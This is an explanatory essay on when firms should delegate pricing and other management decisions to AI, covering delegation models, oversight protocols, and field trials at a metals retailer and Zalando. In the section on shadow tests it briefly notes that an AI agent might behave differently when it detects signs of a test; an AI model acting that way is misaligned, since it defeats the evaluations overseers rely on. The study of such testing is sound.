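For the metals supplier, the right margin on a quote could be anywhere from 20 to 60 per cent. Pricing software built to maximise this quarter's profit might set every margin 8 points too high, because it doesn't account for customers who never come back. Eight points is a fifth of the range, so the best ceiling is four-fifths of the way up, at 52 per cent. If the software overshot by 20 points or more, the supplier should fix the margin at 40 per cent and not use the software.

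Fixing a number also has drawbacks, which is why firms give managers discretion. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (Fagan, 2026) gives the example of a manager told to buy raw materials at a set price. If the market falls, the company misses the saving. The manager may also have heard rumours about a supplier's labour troubles that the instructions don't cover. Fagan expects this kind of discretion to lose value wherever a decision becomes computable, but notes that no corporation has yet eliminated it, because some changes are unforeseeable.

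Holmström's result is awkward to apply to AI in one respect, because the boss in the model knows her subordinate's bias, as a sales manager knows that people on commission want to close the sale. A supplier that knew its software always overshot by 8 points could just subtract 8. Bounds on AI are more useful against errors that nobody can predict. These could go in either direction, so the firm needs a floor as well as a ceiling.

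Bounds can also encourage people to find things out. Ball and Gao (2024) studied a subordinate who has to make an effort to learn the facts. The best set of permitted decisions sometimes has a gap, which makes staying ignorant less attractive. If salespeople could not use the usual 36 per cent margin on large orders, they would have to find out whether 30 or 42 per cent suited the customer. *Delegation with Endogenous States*, by Gerardi, Maestri and Monzon, covers a case where the subordinate's unseen effort changes the situation itself, as when a salesperson's visits make customers keener to buy. There too, the boss has to weigh the subordinate's freedom to adapt against the need to make him work.

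### Good software and inattentive people

Software does not need encouragement to make an effort, but the people who check it do. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the boss chooses *E*, her chance of learning the facts, so that

(1 − *α·e*)·*B* = *g*′(*E*)

The left side is what she gains from being slightly better informed, and the right side is what it costs her. For pricing software *e* is 1, so the gain is (1 − *α*)·*B*, where *α* is the share of the profit *B* that its proposals earn. With *B* at $100 and a checking cost of $50 × *E*², the salesperson should check 40 per cent of quotes if *α* is 0.6, but only 5 per cent if it is 0.95. As the software gets better, checking it finds less, so it makes sense for people to check less.

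This is efficient when the remaining errors are small, but if one could cost $5 million, the firm has lost its safeguard against it just as the software's record started to look good.

Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) built on this model in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*. Miller (2020), in an account for general readers, uses the example of driver assistance. AI may detect what is around a car far better than a person can, but it often copes badly with unusual circumstances such as erratic drivers. Someone therefore has to stay alert, and giving the AI too much authority can reduce people's motivation to do so. In the formal model, the AI's choices match the firm's aims more closely than an employee's do, but the employee can discover useful information if he makes the effort. A firm that wants this effort is more likely to leave the decision to him,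 to spend less on making the AI reliable, or even to adopt a biased AI.

A less accurate AI can be the better purchase if people check its work. For example, one system misprices 1 quote in 100, and the salespeople trust it so much that they have stopped checking. At $5,000 per error, its mistakes cost an average of $50 per quote. A weaker system misprices 1 quote in 25, but the salespeople know it is unreliable and catch nine in ten of its errors, so the remaining errors cost an average of $20 per quote. The firm should choose the weaker system if checking costs less than $30 per quote.

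Probably few firms should deliberately buy the weaker system. A firm could instead buy the better one and mix known errors into the queue to keep people alert, as airports do by showing X-ray screeners fake images of weapons. The weaker system's advantage also disappears as AI improves. A system that misprices 1 quote in 1,000 costs $5 per quote with nobody watching, which is less than the $20 for the weaker system even before counting the cost of human attention. The argument still depends on how well the AI performs, but it is unusual because a modest improvement in AI can make delegation worse before a larger one makes it better.

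### Letting evidence set the AI's authority

Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, turns the case-by-case limit into a calculation that a firm repeats before every decision. The firm needs two recommendations, one from the AI and one from a reference process that it has validated independently. It then acts on a weighted average:

decision = *w* × AI's recommendation + (1 − *w*) × reference recommendation

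The weight *w* on the software's price measures the AI's authority. If the software proposes $2.60 a pound, the salesperson proposes $2.20 and *w* is 0.25, the customer pays $2.30.

To choose *w*, the policy first uses Bayes' rule to update the probabilities of hidden conditions, such as a rising or a collapsing market. It then calculates a quantity that Dixon calls Belief-at-Risk:

Belief-at-Risk = *H* × (1 + *D*) × *C*

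*H* measures how uncertain those probabilities are, *D* how sharply they have just moved, and *C* the loss to expect under them. The best *w* gives the highest expected return, taking later decisions into account, after penalties for Belief-at-Risk, financial risk, departing from the reference and the cost of intervening. The Belief-at-Risk penalty is multiplied by *w*, so uncertainty matters only to the extent that the AI has authority. The AI's statements about its own confidence have no direct effect on *w*, which stayed at 0.761 when Dixon changed only those statements.

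Dixon tested the policy on simulated investments, with 500 runs for each of four kinds of AI. The average annual growth was:

| Simulated AI | Reference alone | AI alone | Dixon's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 2.0% | −0.4% | 1.3% |
| Fragile | 5.3% | −2.5% | 5.6% |
| Improving | 4.1% | 7.5% | 5.0% |
| Perfect | 4.7% | 8.9% | 6.1% |

The policy prevents most of the damage from a bad or fragile AI, but it yields only a third of the gain available from a perfect one.

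The premium was higher when Dixon replayed real market history with stored AI outputs. With the most reliable AI, following the AI alone gave a Sharpe ratio (return per unit of risk) of 1.56, while the policy gave 0.39. When Dixon gradually improved the AI's evidence in another test, the AI's authority rose from 0.26 to 0.76, as the theory requires, but the Sharpe ratio fell from 1.54 to −0.08. Dixon counts the rise in authority as a success, though a firm would probably care more about the fall in risk-adjusted returns.

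Dixon also compared the policy with five simpler ones, including a fixed weight and a rule that delegates when the AI's reported confidence is high enough. The policy scored best for three of four kinds of AI, but the score penalises much the same things as the policy does. On Sharpe ratio alone, the policy's average rank matched the confidence rule's.

Some of Dixon's assumptions fit pricing and investment much better than they fit other leadership decisions. A firm can average two prices or two budgets, but it cannot average dismissing a warehouse worker and keeping them. The policy also requires a validated reference to fall back on, which at the metals supplier is the salespeople. A firm that delegates successfully for years may stop employing them.

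Rare disasters are a further problem, because a policy that relies on experience gathers evidence about them slowly. Suppose a firm starts with a 50 per cent belief that the good AI from the worked example has the 1-in-10,000 fault. A run of 5,000 clean decisions has a 61 per cent chance of occurring even if the fault is there, so by Bayes' rule the belief only falls to 38 per cent. But the expected cost of the fault falls from $250 to $189 per decision, which is less than the $200 the AI saves. A firm that goes by averages would now delegate, although it would need another 25,000 clean decisions to rule out the fault with 95 per cent confidence. That may be right for a bank that can absorb a $5 million loss, but it would be reckless for a metals supplier that can't. In both cases the answer depends on the arbitrary initial belief of 50 per cent.

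### A protocol for keeping people in a role

Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026), in *When Not to Automate*, start from the opposite end. They work at the AI lab of the bank Santander, and they think that ordinary cost-benefit analysis leaves out the damage automation does to a firm over many years. Their protocol puts each role through five gates in order:

1. Automation must bring a net benefit of at least 15 per cent, or people keep the role.
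2. The risk of losing expertise that nobody has written down must score below 0.70, or people keep the role.
3. The loss of resilience, meaning the ability to cope when systems fail, must score below 0.70, or people keep the role.
4. Regulatory exposure must score below 0.70, or AI does the work under human supervision.
5. The damage to trust and morale must score below 0.70, or AI assists while a person decides.

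A role that passes every gate still gets human supervision if the weighted average of its four risk scores is 0.60 or more. This catches roles that are moderately risky on all four scores.

Each score comes from a questionnaire. The second gate, for example, uses

0.4 × (1 − *κ*) + 0.3 × *IR* + 0.3 × *CM*

where *κ* is how far the work can be written down, *IR* is how hard the skill would be to rebuild and *CM* is how much depends on it. The lab's four illustrations come out in sensible places. AI may take over invoice entry. People keep senior software architecture reviews, which score 0.80 for lost expertise, and the triage of production incidents, which scores 0.82 for lost resilience. AI may help with the coaching of managers, but a person stays in charge.

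The metals salesperson would probably pass the second gate. Suppose the job needs the maximum level of expert judgement, three years' experience and six months' training. Suppose also that it has little documentation, that a fifth of cases are exceptions, that only a few people have the knowledge it needs, that errors do medium harm and that one other task relies on it. The score is then about 0.45. On this formula, a job that consists largely of expert judgement can still be safe to automate if newcomers learn it fairly quickly and mistakes are not too serious.

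None of the four risk scores includes how accurately the AI does the work. Accuracy counts at most as a financial benefit at the first gate. A more accurate AI therefore makes no difference to a role that fails the second gate, so the procedure looks case by case but contains a bright-line rule. The protocol does provide for regular reviews, and the lab has proposed projecting the scores up to five years ahead, though its software does not do this yet. On the default assumptions, the score for architecture reviews rises by 0.03 a year and the score for incident triage falls only to 0.72 after five years, so neither role would reopen to AI in that time.

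Rodríguez Arias and colleagues justify this caution by arguing that a firm that keeps its people can automate later, but may never recover their knowledge once it is lost. This is a good reason to wait, however well AI performs. But in the worked example without the rare disaster, each year the firm delays using an AI that is in fact good costs it $200,000 at 1,000 decisions a year, and it can't recover that money either.

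The numbers in the protocol come from a consensus inside the lab, and a study of how past automation decisions turned out has no results yet. Nobody has measured whether two people filling in the questionnaire for the same role would agree. At least one formula seems backwards. The lab values people partly because they notice new kinds of threat, yet a role that detects such threats gets a lower risk score for automation than one that doesn't. The difference is about 0.17, which is enough to lower a role's score from 0.82 to 0.65 and get it through the resilience gate.

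One part of the protocol addresses the earlier worry that individually sensible delegations add up. The lab calculates the share of a process's working time taken up by automated steps and issues a warning at 80 per cent. In its example, a loan application goes through five steps of equal length. If AI does all five, the warning appears. If a person supervises the underwriting because the law requires it, the share is exactly 80 per cent but no warning appears. The warning would appear if the bank kept the same person there by choice. This seemingly arbitrary distinction has some justification, because a bank can drop a voluntary safeguard next quarter but cannot drop a legal one.

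### Committing to a limit

Managers can loosen a revisable limit without learning anything new about the AI. In Dixon's policy, they set the Belief-at-Risk penalty. Cutting it from 2.5 to 0.5 in the historical replay raised the AI's authority from 0.54 to 0.75. A sales director losing orders to a faster rival would be tempted to cut the penalty too.

Competition can make this happen even when everyone sees the danger. Suppose there are two metals suppliers. A supplier that delegates pricing while its rival does not takes $100,000 a year of profit from the rival, but delegating also exposes it to a risk of disaster with an expected cost of $60,000 a year. Whatever the rival does, each supplier is $40,000 a year better off if it delegates. If both delegate, neither takes profit from the other, and each is $60,000 a year worse off than if neither had delegated. Both would gain from a ban that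 bound them both, but a supplier that adopted one alone would lose $100,000 a year to its rival. A private agreement between them would also be risky, because an agreement between competitors about how they set prices might break competition law.

A firm can have reasons to bind itself even without rivals. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that someone who always does what is best at the time may do worse overall than someone who has to follow a rule. In one of their examples, a government that doesn't want houses on a flood plain says it will not build dams to protect them. People build there anyway, because they know the government will find the dams worthwhile once the houses exist. The paper's main result favours rules, although Fagan cites it in support of discretion.

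Something similar could happen when the metals supplier promises not to replace its salespeople and asks them to write down how they set prices so that software can learn from them. Once the software has learned, the firm can profit by breaking its promise. The salespeople expect this, so they write down as little as possible. A ban that the firm could not lift, perhaps in a union contract, might get it better records and better pricing advice. This reason for a ban does not weaken as AI improves, because better AI makes breaking the promise more tempting.

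In a related point about lay-offs, Aghion and Tirole argue that owners often leave restructuring and discipline to managers whose aims lie between the owners' and the staff's. Employees then have less to fear from the owners and more reason to show initiative. AI that followed the owners' aims exactly would take away this reassurance, even if each of its decisions, taken alone, was more profitable. A firm therefore has a selfish reason to keep people in charge of dismissals, but only where managers are more lenient than the owners would be and the staff know it.

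Aghion and Tirole use the term "contingent delegation" for an arrangement between a ban and full delegation. The subordinate acts without asking, and the boss can reverse the decision afterwards at a cost, which she does only when the stakes are higher than that cost. A case-by-case limit on AI works similarly, but the cost of reversal grows as the firm loses the people who know how to price. If taking pricing back would cost the supplier $200,000 in the first year and $3 million ten years later, it would by then tolerate losses of almost $3 million before acting. To keep the limit revisable in practice, the firm has to keep paying people to price some orders.

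A ban has the opposite weakness, because it can outlast the reason for it. If the AI in the worked example improved until it was certain to be the good kind, with no risk of disaster, a ban would cost $200,000 a year. Nobody would see the loss, since the firm would have no record of what the AI would have done. The salespeople whose jobs the ban protects would know what they stood to lose if it were lifted, while customers who might have had better prices would not know to complain.

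A firm can reduce this problem by allowing shadow tests during the ban and by giving the ban an expiry date, as the board did with its ban on dismissals by AI in the earlier example. In the worked example, a three-year ban would cost at most $600,000, even if the AI was good from the first day. But the firm will still face pressure to delegate when the ban expires.

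## Why it is hard to test AI against a firm's own experts

A shadow test at the metals supplier would give two prices for every quote, one from the salesperson and one from the software. The customer would respond to only one of them, which makes it hard to tell which is better. Profits also vary so much between orders that luck could hide a real difference for years. Pricing is still one of the easier leadership decisions to test, because firms do it so often.

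### What counts as a good price

The simplest test, counting how often the software agrees with the salesperson, treats her price as the right answer, so the software can at best equal her. Suppose she prices the same order twice, at a 30 per cent margin after a good day and 42 per cent after a bad one. Software that quotes 36 per cent both times disagrees with her twice and scores zero, even if 36 per cent was the most profitable margin.

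Judgmental bootstrapping takes advantage of this kind of inconsistency. For each salesperson at the metals retailer, Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer fitted an equation of the form

log(*m* / (1 − *m*)) = *a* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …

where *m* is the margin she quoted, *a* depends on the customer, and each *x* is a fact such as the weight of the order, the cost of the metal or how often the customer buys. The fitting procedure finds the weights *w* that best reproduce her past margins, and ignores whether customers accepted them. For a new order, the equation gives roughly the margin she would quote on a typical day.

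The psychologist Paul Meehl started this line of research with a 1954 book that compared clinicians' predictions with those of simple formulas. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg fitted formulas to clinicians' diagnoses and found that the formulas were usually more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) concluded from Meehl's book and the research it inspired that formulas with well-chosen weights beat clinical intuition when the outcome and the clues used to predict it are both numerical.

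An equation from this literature shows when a copy beats the original. If accuracy means the correlation between a judgement and the right answer, then

expert's accuracy = *G·P·S* + *C*·√(1 − *P*²)·√(1 − *S*²)

where *P* is how well the recorded facts predict the right answer, *G* is how closely the expert's weights match the best ones, and *S* is how consistently she applies them. *C* measures whether her departures from her own formula are good ones. As *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* explains, the copy has perfect consistency, so its accuracy is just *G·P*.

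The retailer's equation explained about 67 per cent of the variation in margins, which corresponds to an *S* of about 0.82. If *G* is 0.9 and *P* is 0.7 (both invented), the copy's accuracy is 0.63 and the salesperson's is 0.52 + 0.41 × *C*. She is more accurate than her copy only if *C* is above about 0.28. If her departures from her usual price mostly reflect her mood, *C* is near zero and the copy is more accurate. She may well be more accurate than the copy if she departs mainly when a caller sounds desperate.

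A copy also keeps any mistake the salesperson makes consistently. The retailer judged its salespeople on their margins, not on total profit, so a copy may charge too much for the same reason they did. If the copy outperforms the salesperson, that doesn't prove it has captured much expertise. In *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (1972), Dawes argued that even linear models with random weights were superior to real judges, as long as each clue counted in the right direction. Much of the copy's advantage may therefore come from consistency alone.

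To find out whether a price was good, a firm needs a measure of success other than the expert's opinion. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) pooled earlier studies and found that models of people's judgments did better than the people themselves, particularly in studies with an objective measure of success. Profit is such a measure, but a firm can observe it only for the price it quoted.

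### The prices nobody quoted

If the machine shop accepts $2.19 a pound, it would presumably have accepted $2.05 too, but nobody knows whether it would have accepted the software's $2.35. If it refuses $2.19, it would also have refused $2.35 but might have accepted $2.05.

Suppose 100 machine shops each ask for 117 pounds of metal that cost the firm $1.40 a pound. The salespeople quote them all $2.19 a pound, 57 accept, and the firm makes about $5,270. The software would have quoted $2.35, and the firm would have made between nothing and about $6,340, depending on how many of the 57 would have paid that. The software's price is better if at least 48 would have, but the firm cannot tell from its records how many would.

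Researchers call this the selective labels problem, after the paper *The Selective Labels Problem*. The standard example is bail. A judge releases or jails a defendant before trial, partly by predicting what the defendant would do if released. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) examines whether an algorithm could predict this better, but the outcomes were known only for defendants whom judges had released. If the algorithm would have released someone whom the judge jailed, nobody can check whether that person would have committed a crime.

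They partly got round this because some judges are stricter than others and cases reach them more or less at random. Researchers can take the people whom lenient judges released and have the algorithm pick which of them to jail, until it has jailed as many people as a strict judge would. Everyone the algorithm leaves free was actually released, so the researchers know what those people did. This would work less well at the metals retailer, where customers deal with their regular salesperson nearly 80 per cent of the time, so a salesperson with high prices and high profits may just have richer customers.

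The usual alternative is a demand model, which estimates how likely each customer is to accept each price. The estimated profit from any price is then

(price − cost) × probability that the customer accepts

Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer copied the salespeople's pricing instead of calculating the best prices, partly to avoid assumptions about competitors and about how far ahead customers look. But they still needed a demand model to test full automation. They assumed that the probability that a customer accepts follows a smooth S-shaped curve as the price changes, and that the curve would keep the same shape if software set every price.

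Their model estimated that the salespeople's own prices would earn $2.42 million over six months, about 3 per cent more than the $2.35 million they actually earned. That is a fairly good fit, but the error is large relative to the 4.9 per cent gain the model estimated from full automation. The same model estimated both sides of the comparison, so the errors may largely cancel out, unless it was wrong about customers' reactions at exactly the prices where software and salespeople differ. An earlier version of the analysis, in Karlinsky Shichor's *Automation, Decision Making and Business to Business Pricing* (2018), estimated a similar gain of 5.3 per cent.

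### What the salesperson hears on the phone

A demand model can be badly wrong if the salesperson acted on information that nobody recorded. Suppose 20 of 100 callers need metal urgently. The salesperson can hear this, so she quotes them $2.80 a pound, and 18 accept. She quotes the other 80 callers $2.19, and 40 accept. The records show that 90 per cent of customers accept the high price and 50 per cent accept the low one.

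An analyst who has only the records would recommend charging everyone $2.80 and predict an average profit of $1.26 a pound across all quotes. But if only 8 of the 80 ordinary callers would pay $2.80, the average would actually be 36 cents, less than the 57 cents the salesperson was making.

These comparisons often assume that no such hidden factor exists. Shroff, Feller and Goel warn that predictions about algorithms that make medical or bail decisions can be wrong when this assumption is false.

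One remedy is to look for differences in price that have nothing to do with the customer. Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer used what the retailer paid for the metal. An expensive batch raises the price for all callers, whether or not they need the metal urgently, which helps to separate the effect of price from that of urgency. This works only if the retailer's cost affects the customer's decision solely through the price. If competitors' prices rose at the same time, customers could not have found a cheaper seller, and the model would underestimate how much a high price puts them off. Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer think this is unlikely to be a big problem, because metal can sit in the retailer's warehouse for six months. The assumption is reasonable, but the retailer's records alone can't prove it.

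*Demand Estimation Using Managerial Responses to Automated Price Recommendations* estimates hotel demand using managers' frequent delays in acting on recommended prices. Guests see the old price until the manager acts, so the delays create price differences that the guests did not cause. But if managers are slowest when the hotel is full, the delays are related to demand and the estimate is biased.

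Hidden information may also make the salesperson better at the job. Many of the retailer's salespeople said that the software might suit their colleagues but that their own customers were "different". *The Value of Context* (Iakovlev and Liang, 2024) studies when this kind of argument holds. In its model, a long list of yes-or-no facts determines the right evaluation of a person. An algorithm sees a large set of these facts, the same set for everyone, while a human evaluator sees fewer but can pick the ones that matter most for each person. The "value of context" is how much the best possible choice of extra facts would help, compared with having only the standard ones.

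A mathematical proof shows that if nobody knows in advance which of the extra facts matter, the expected value of context shrinks towards zero as the list of facts gets longer. A human who learns a few facts about someone still has to average over all the people who share them, and when the list is long, this average barely moves whichever facts she picks. Anyone who benefits from a more accurate evaluation should then prefer the algorithm. If the algorithm has 90 per cent of the facts and the human has 10 per cent, a list of 14 facts can be long enough for this to hold. The result reverses for people who lose more from a harsh evaluation than they gain from an equally generous one.

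This is a good reply to a salesperson who says only that every customer is different, but not to one who says that urgent customers pay more, because she knows in advance which fact matters. Iakovlev and Liang also leave out cases in which the human has information that the algorithm cannot get. The supplier should therefore ask salespeople what they listen for and record it. A language model could pick out signs of urgency in transcripts of the calls. The software would then have more of the salesperson's information, but only for new quotes, since nobody transcribed the old calls.

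### How many quotes a trial needs

A randomised trial avoids the problem of hidden information. If a coin toss decides whose price the customer gets, both groups will have about the same number of urgent callers. But some orders earn thousands of dollars and many earn nothing, so one or two large orders can make either group look better.

Suppose the average profit is $100 per quote, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of $400. The firm wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference, using the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance. The number of quotes it needs in each group is

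*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 400² / *d*²

where *d* is the difference in dollars. A difference of 5 per cent, or $5, takes about 100,000 quotes per group. A difference of 11 per cent takes about 21,000. The metals retailer handled 67,851 quotes in 16 months, so at that rate the larger difference would take about ten months to detect and the smaller one almost four years.

The retailer's own trial lasted eight days and covered 2,075 quotes, yet it found a statistically significant gain of about 11 per cent. It used a rank test, which puts all the results in order of size and checks whether one group tends to rank higher. Because an enormous order counts only as the top result, the test can detect a consistent difference with far fewer quotes than a comparison of averages. But the firm's income depends on the average, including enormous orders, so a rank test is less direct evidence of a gain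 in income.

A firm can also reduce the number of quotes it needs by removing some of the noise. If the size of the order and the cost of the metal explain three-quarters of the variation in profit, adjusting for them cuts the required sample by three-quarters, to about 25,000 per group for the 5 per cent difference. The firm can also leave out quotes on which the software and the salesperson agree. If they agree half the time, the difference on the remaining quotes is twice as large, so the trial needs only a quarter as many quotes, and the firm has to wait for half as many to come in. Larger companies also have more sales to test on. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two large trials at the online fashion retailer Zalando.

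None of this helps much with a decision a firm makes twice a year, such as whether to buy another company. With the same ratio of noise to profit, detecting an 11 per cent difference would take about 21,000 years. Even if AI were better by a full standard deviation, a huge improvement, the trial would need 16 decisions per group and last 16 years.

The same arithmetic applies to the people who make these decisions now. A chief executive who has bought twelve companies has made too few purchases to show that she is good at it, unless her results are extraordinary. A board that refuses to delegate takeovers to AI for lack of testing should admit that its chief executive hasn't been tested either.

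### Customers who remember earlier prices

Even a large trial can mislead if it ends before customers have adjusted to the new prices. *Dynamic Pricing and Learning with Long-term Reference Effects* (Agrawal and Tang, 2024) models customers who judge a price against the average of all the seller's past prices.

Suppose the machine shop has received 30 quotes at $2.30 a pound and the software now quotes $2.10. The new price looks 20 cents cheap, so the shop is more likely to buy. After 30 quotes at $2.10, the average of all the quotes has fallen to $2.20, and the same price looks only 10 cents cheap. A short trial would record the shop's initial enthusiasm but miss the decline. A short trial of higher prices would make them look worse than they would after customers got used to them.

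Agrawal and Tang show that in their model a seller does nearly as well as possible by starting with a high price and gradually lowering it. A seller who ignores the effect of past prices and keeps one price does much worse. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the resulting loss as linear, meaning it grows in proportion to time. A firm losing $1,000 a month this way will still be losing about $1,000 a month years later, however much sales data it collects, unless it starts accounting for past prices.

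A firm that wants to measure slow effects must assign each customer to either the software or the salespeople and then wait. The retailer assigned individual quotes instead, so the same customer could get a price influenced by the software on Monday and an ordinary one on Tuesday. If the Monday price annoyed the customer, the damage might show up in Tuesday's result and count against the salespeople. Assigning customers would fix this, but the retailer had only 3,863 of them in its data, and a few very large ones could dominate the result. Damage to a firm's reputation is even harder to measure, because customers in one group may hear about the prices in the other.

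### Overrides and new versions

Pricing software often keeps learning from the results of its prices. If people can override it, they also affect what it learns. *Human-in-the-Loop Contextual Bandits for Short-Term Rental Dynamic Pricing* (2026) models this by assuming that, in a situation *x*, the manager accepts the recommended price with probability *p*(*x*) and otherwise substitutes her own. The software has full control when *p*(*x*) is 1 and none when it is 0.

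Suppose the metals supplier's software recommends $2.50 for small urgent orders and the salesperson always changes it to $2.19. There is then no data on how customers respond to $2.50, so the software can't be used to check whether she was right. After a year, its track record reflects the joint performance of software and salesperson, and it may price quite differently once she is gone.

Overrides can also help. CRA's *Human-in-the-loop dynamic pricing* (2026) summarises a model by Chen, Cohen, Miao and Wang in which software and managers together can outperform either alone. This requires managers' prices that differ enough from the software's to give it new information, but are not so biased that they cancel out its advantage. Early overrides are valuable mainly because they improve what the software learns, and later ones because they correct its mistakes. A test in the first month could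 therefore poorly predict how useful the managers will be in the second year.

People can also learn from the software, which makes the groups harder to compare. A salesperson who sees several recommendations above her own prices may start charging more on quotes where she gets no recommendation. Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer looked for this effect and found no sign that a recommendation on one quote affected the next. Their finding is reassuring for an eight-day trial, but less so for one that lasts four years.

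An email that recommends a price makes the salesperson look at her quote again, and a second look might improve it whatever the email recommends. To avoid crediting the software with that improvement, they also sent the comparison group an email, but without a recommended price. Salespeople in that group moved their prices towards the software's in 14 per cent of cases without seeing its price, compared with 19 per cent among those who saw it.

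In a four-year trial, the supplier would probably replace the AI several times. If the firm kept using the original version, assuming the supplier still offered it, the trial would produce good evidence about an outdated system. If the firm upgraded during the trial, the result would be an average over several systems, and the latest might have the least data.

AI is easier to test than people in one respect. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, points out that a firm can run an AI system on cases that people have already decided, but cannot ask a loan officer to decide an old case again as if for the first time. The metals supplier could run a new version of its system on last year's quotes in an afternoon. If the new prices matched the old version's on 98 per cent of the quotes, most of the earlier evidence would still apply. For the other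 2 per cent, the firm would again not know how customers would have responded.

### Why diagnosis is easier to test

Testing AI on medical diagnosis avoids several of these problems. In *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026), Microsoft AI compared its system MAI-DxO with generalist physicians. Both worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI was right 83 per cent of the time and physicians with reference materials 36 per cent. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80 and 47 per cent.

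Each case has a known diagnosis, which stays the same whatever the doctor or the AI concludes, so researchers can score both on the same cases and score a new version of the AI as soon as it is released. They also need far fewer cases. By a calculation similar to the one for pricing, about 14 cases per group would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference as large as that between 83 and 36 per cent.

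The simulation also gives the AI and the physicians the same information. Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer make a similar point about X-rays, where the image should contain most of what the doctor needs. A real patient's tone of voice may reveal something that no written case includes, so a simulated test might underestimate a good doctor. When a doctor has to choose between drugs, there is also the same problem of missing outcomes as in pricing, because nobody can observe how the patient would have done on the other drug.

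Few leadership decisions resemble diagnosis in this way. Forecasting next month's sales does, because the firm will learn the true figure whichever forecast it used. A firm could therefore have excellent evidence that AI predicts sales better than its managers do, but very little evidence about whether AI or the managers should set prices.

### Combining shadow tests, old records and trials

A shadow test is safe and cheap. It can catch absurd quotes and reveal that the software disagrees with the salespeople mostly about large orders. An AI agent might behave differently if it detects signs of a test, but simple pricing software can't. A shadow test can't give an exact figure for profit, because nobody charges the software's prices.

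It can sometimes give a range, though. D'Amour uses the example of a lender that wants to compare AI with its loan officers. Suppose the officers refuse 400 of 1,000 applications and the AI would approve 100 of those 400. If a bad loan costs $1,000 and refusing a good borrower costs $200 in lost interest, then on those 100 applications the AI is somewhere between $100,000 worse than the officers and $20,000 better. In general, with the cost of a bad loan set to 1, the width of the range per application is

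(1 + *ℓ*) × the share that people refuse and AI would approve

where *ℓ* is the cost of refusing a good borrower. In the example *ℓ* is 0.2 and the share is 10 per cent, so the width is 0.12, or $120 per application. If the AI disagreed with the officers less often, the range would be narrower. The lender has exact results for applicants whom the officers approved and the AI would refuse, since it knows whether they repaid.

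Comparisons with old records can cover thousands of decisions in a few days, including some from unusual periods such as a crash in metal prices. The estimated profit depends on the demand model, so a firm should check how strong a hidden factor such as urgency would have to be to reverse the result. If the software still looks better after assuming that half the callers who accepted high prices were desperate, a trial is worth running.

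A randomised trial measures what happens to real customers, but only under the arrangement it tests. The retailer tested recommendations, so its result does not directly show what would happen if software set every price. D'Amour describes a method by Ben-Michael and colleagues that uses such trials to compare people who have AI advice with people who don't. Researchers can then measure how much the advice improves decisions and narrow the range of estimates for how well AI would do alone. The two groups approve somewhat different applicants, so researchers see more outcomes than they would from just one group.

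The method assumes that a decision's outcome does not depend on who made it. This is plausible for a loan, since a borrower's ability to repay should not depend on who approved it. It is less certain for the metals supplier, whose customers may accept a price from a salesperson they have known for ten years but refuse the same price in an automated email. For dismissals, the assumption is probably false. A worker dismissed by software may be more likely to sue, and the colleagues who stay may start looking for other jobs. A trial in which managers dismiss people with advice from AI would not show these effects.

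## Field experiments on pricing by managers and algorithms

The fashion retailer Zalando gives its pricing software more authority than the metals retailer did. The software chooses a discount of between 0 and 70 per cent for each product in each country, which takes effect unless a manager overrides it. When Huelden and colleagues studied the company, managers' overrides accounted for about 7 per cent of prices and 15 per cent of revenue. To test the overrides, the company let managers propose prices as usual but ignored their proposals for a random part of the range and kept the software's prices.

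### Managers' discounts at Zalando

Each manager looks after one category, such as men's tall boots, and knows about fashion trends that are hard to record as data. Managers can lower the software's price but not raise it. Their discounts apply in every country, because an average category has about 39,000 products and pricing each one separately for each market would take too long. If a boot sells well in Poland but badly in Spain, the software can discount it in Spain alone, while a manager has to discount it in both countries.

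To find the overrides least likely to be worth keeping, Huelden and colleagues used the company's forecasts to predict the profit margin at the manager's price and at the software's price. They ranked the overrides by how well the manager's margin compared with the software's, and their first trial blocked overrides only from the lower half of this ranking. The trial covered 32,897 products in 12 countries and ran for 15 days without the managers' knowledge. The researchers assigned similar products as a group, so that shoppers were less likely to distort the comparison by switching from a full-price boot to a similar discounted one.

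The second trial covered about 650,000 products in eight countries and ran for 13 days. This time the company blocked every override, whatever its rank. On the products that managers had tried to reprice, blocking had these effects:

| Overrides blocked | Price | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower-ranked half, first trial | +30% | −60% | +237% |
| All, second trial | +14% | −38% | −13% (not significant) |
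| Lower-ranked half, second trial | +14% | −21% | +11% (not significant) |
| Higher-ranked half, second trial | +14% | −51% | −32% |

The 237 per cent figure is less dramatic than it looks, because Huelden and colleagues divided the change in profit by the absolute value of the profit the products would otherwise have made. That profit was positive for one half of the sample and negative for the other. If the worst-ranked overrides were the ones losing money, as seems likely, the company made €137 for every €100 it would otherwise have lost. The second trial blocked the same kind of low-ranked override but did not repeat this success. Revenue fell much less, and the gain in profit could easily be due to chance.

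In the second trial, the effect of blocking all overrides was also not statistically significant, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a 29 per cent fall in profit to a 4 per cent rise, so the managers' overrides may have been worth a great deal. The clearest result is that blocking the higher-ranked half of overrides reduced profit. With those overrides, managers were adding something the software lacked, and a simple forecast could identify them in advance.

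Zalando limits how far its software may change a price in a week and how large a discount it may give. Huelden and colleagues think managers' best overrides were profitable because managers could exceed those limits. If so, the company could get some of the same profit by loosening them. The worst overrides probably did badly because they applied a single discount to all countries. When the company blocked overrides, the price of the same product began to vary more between countries.

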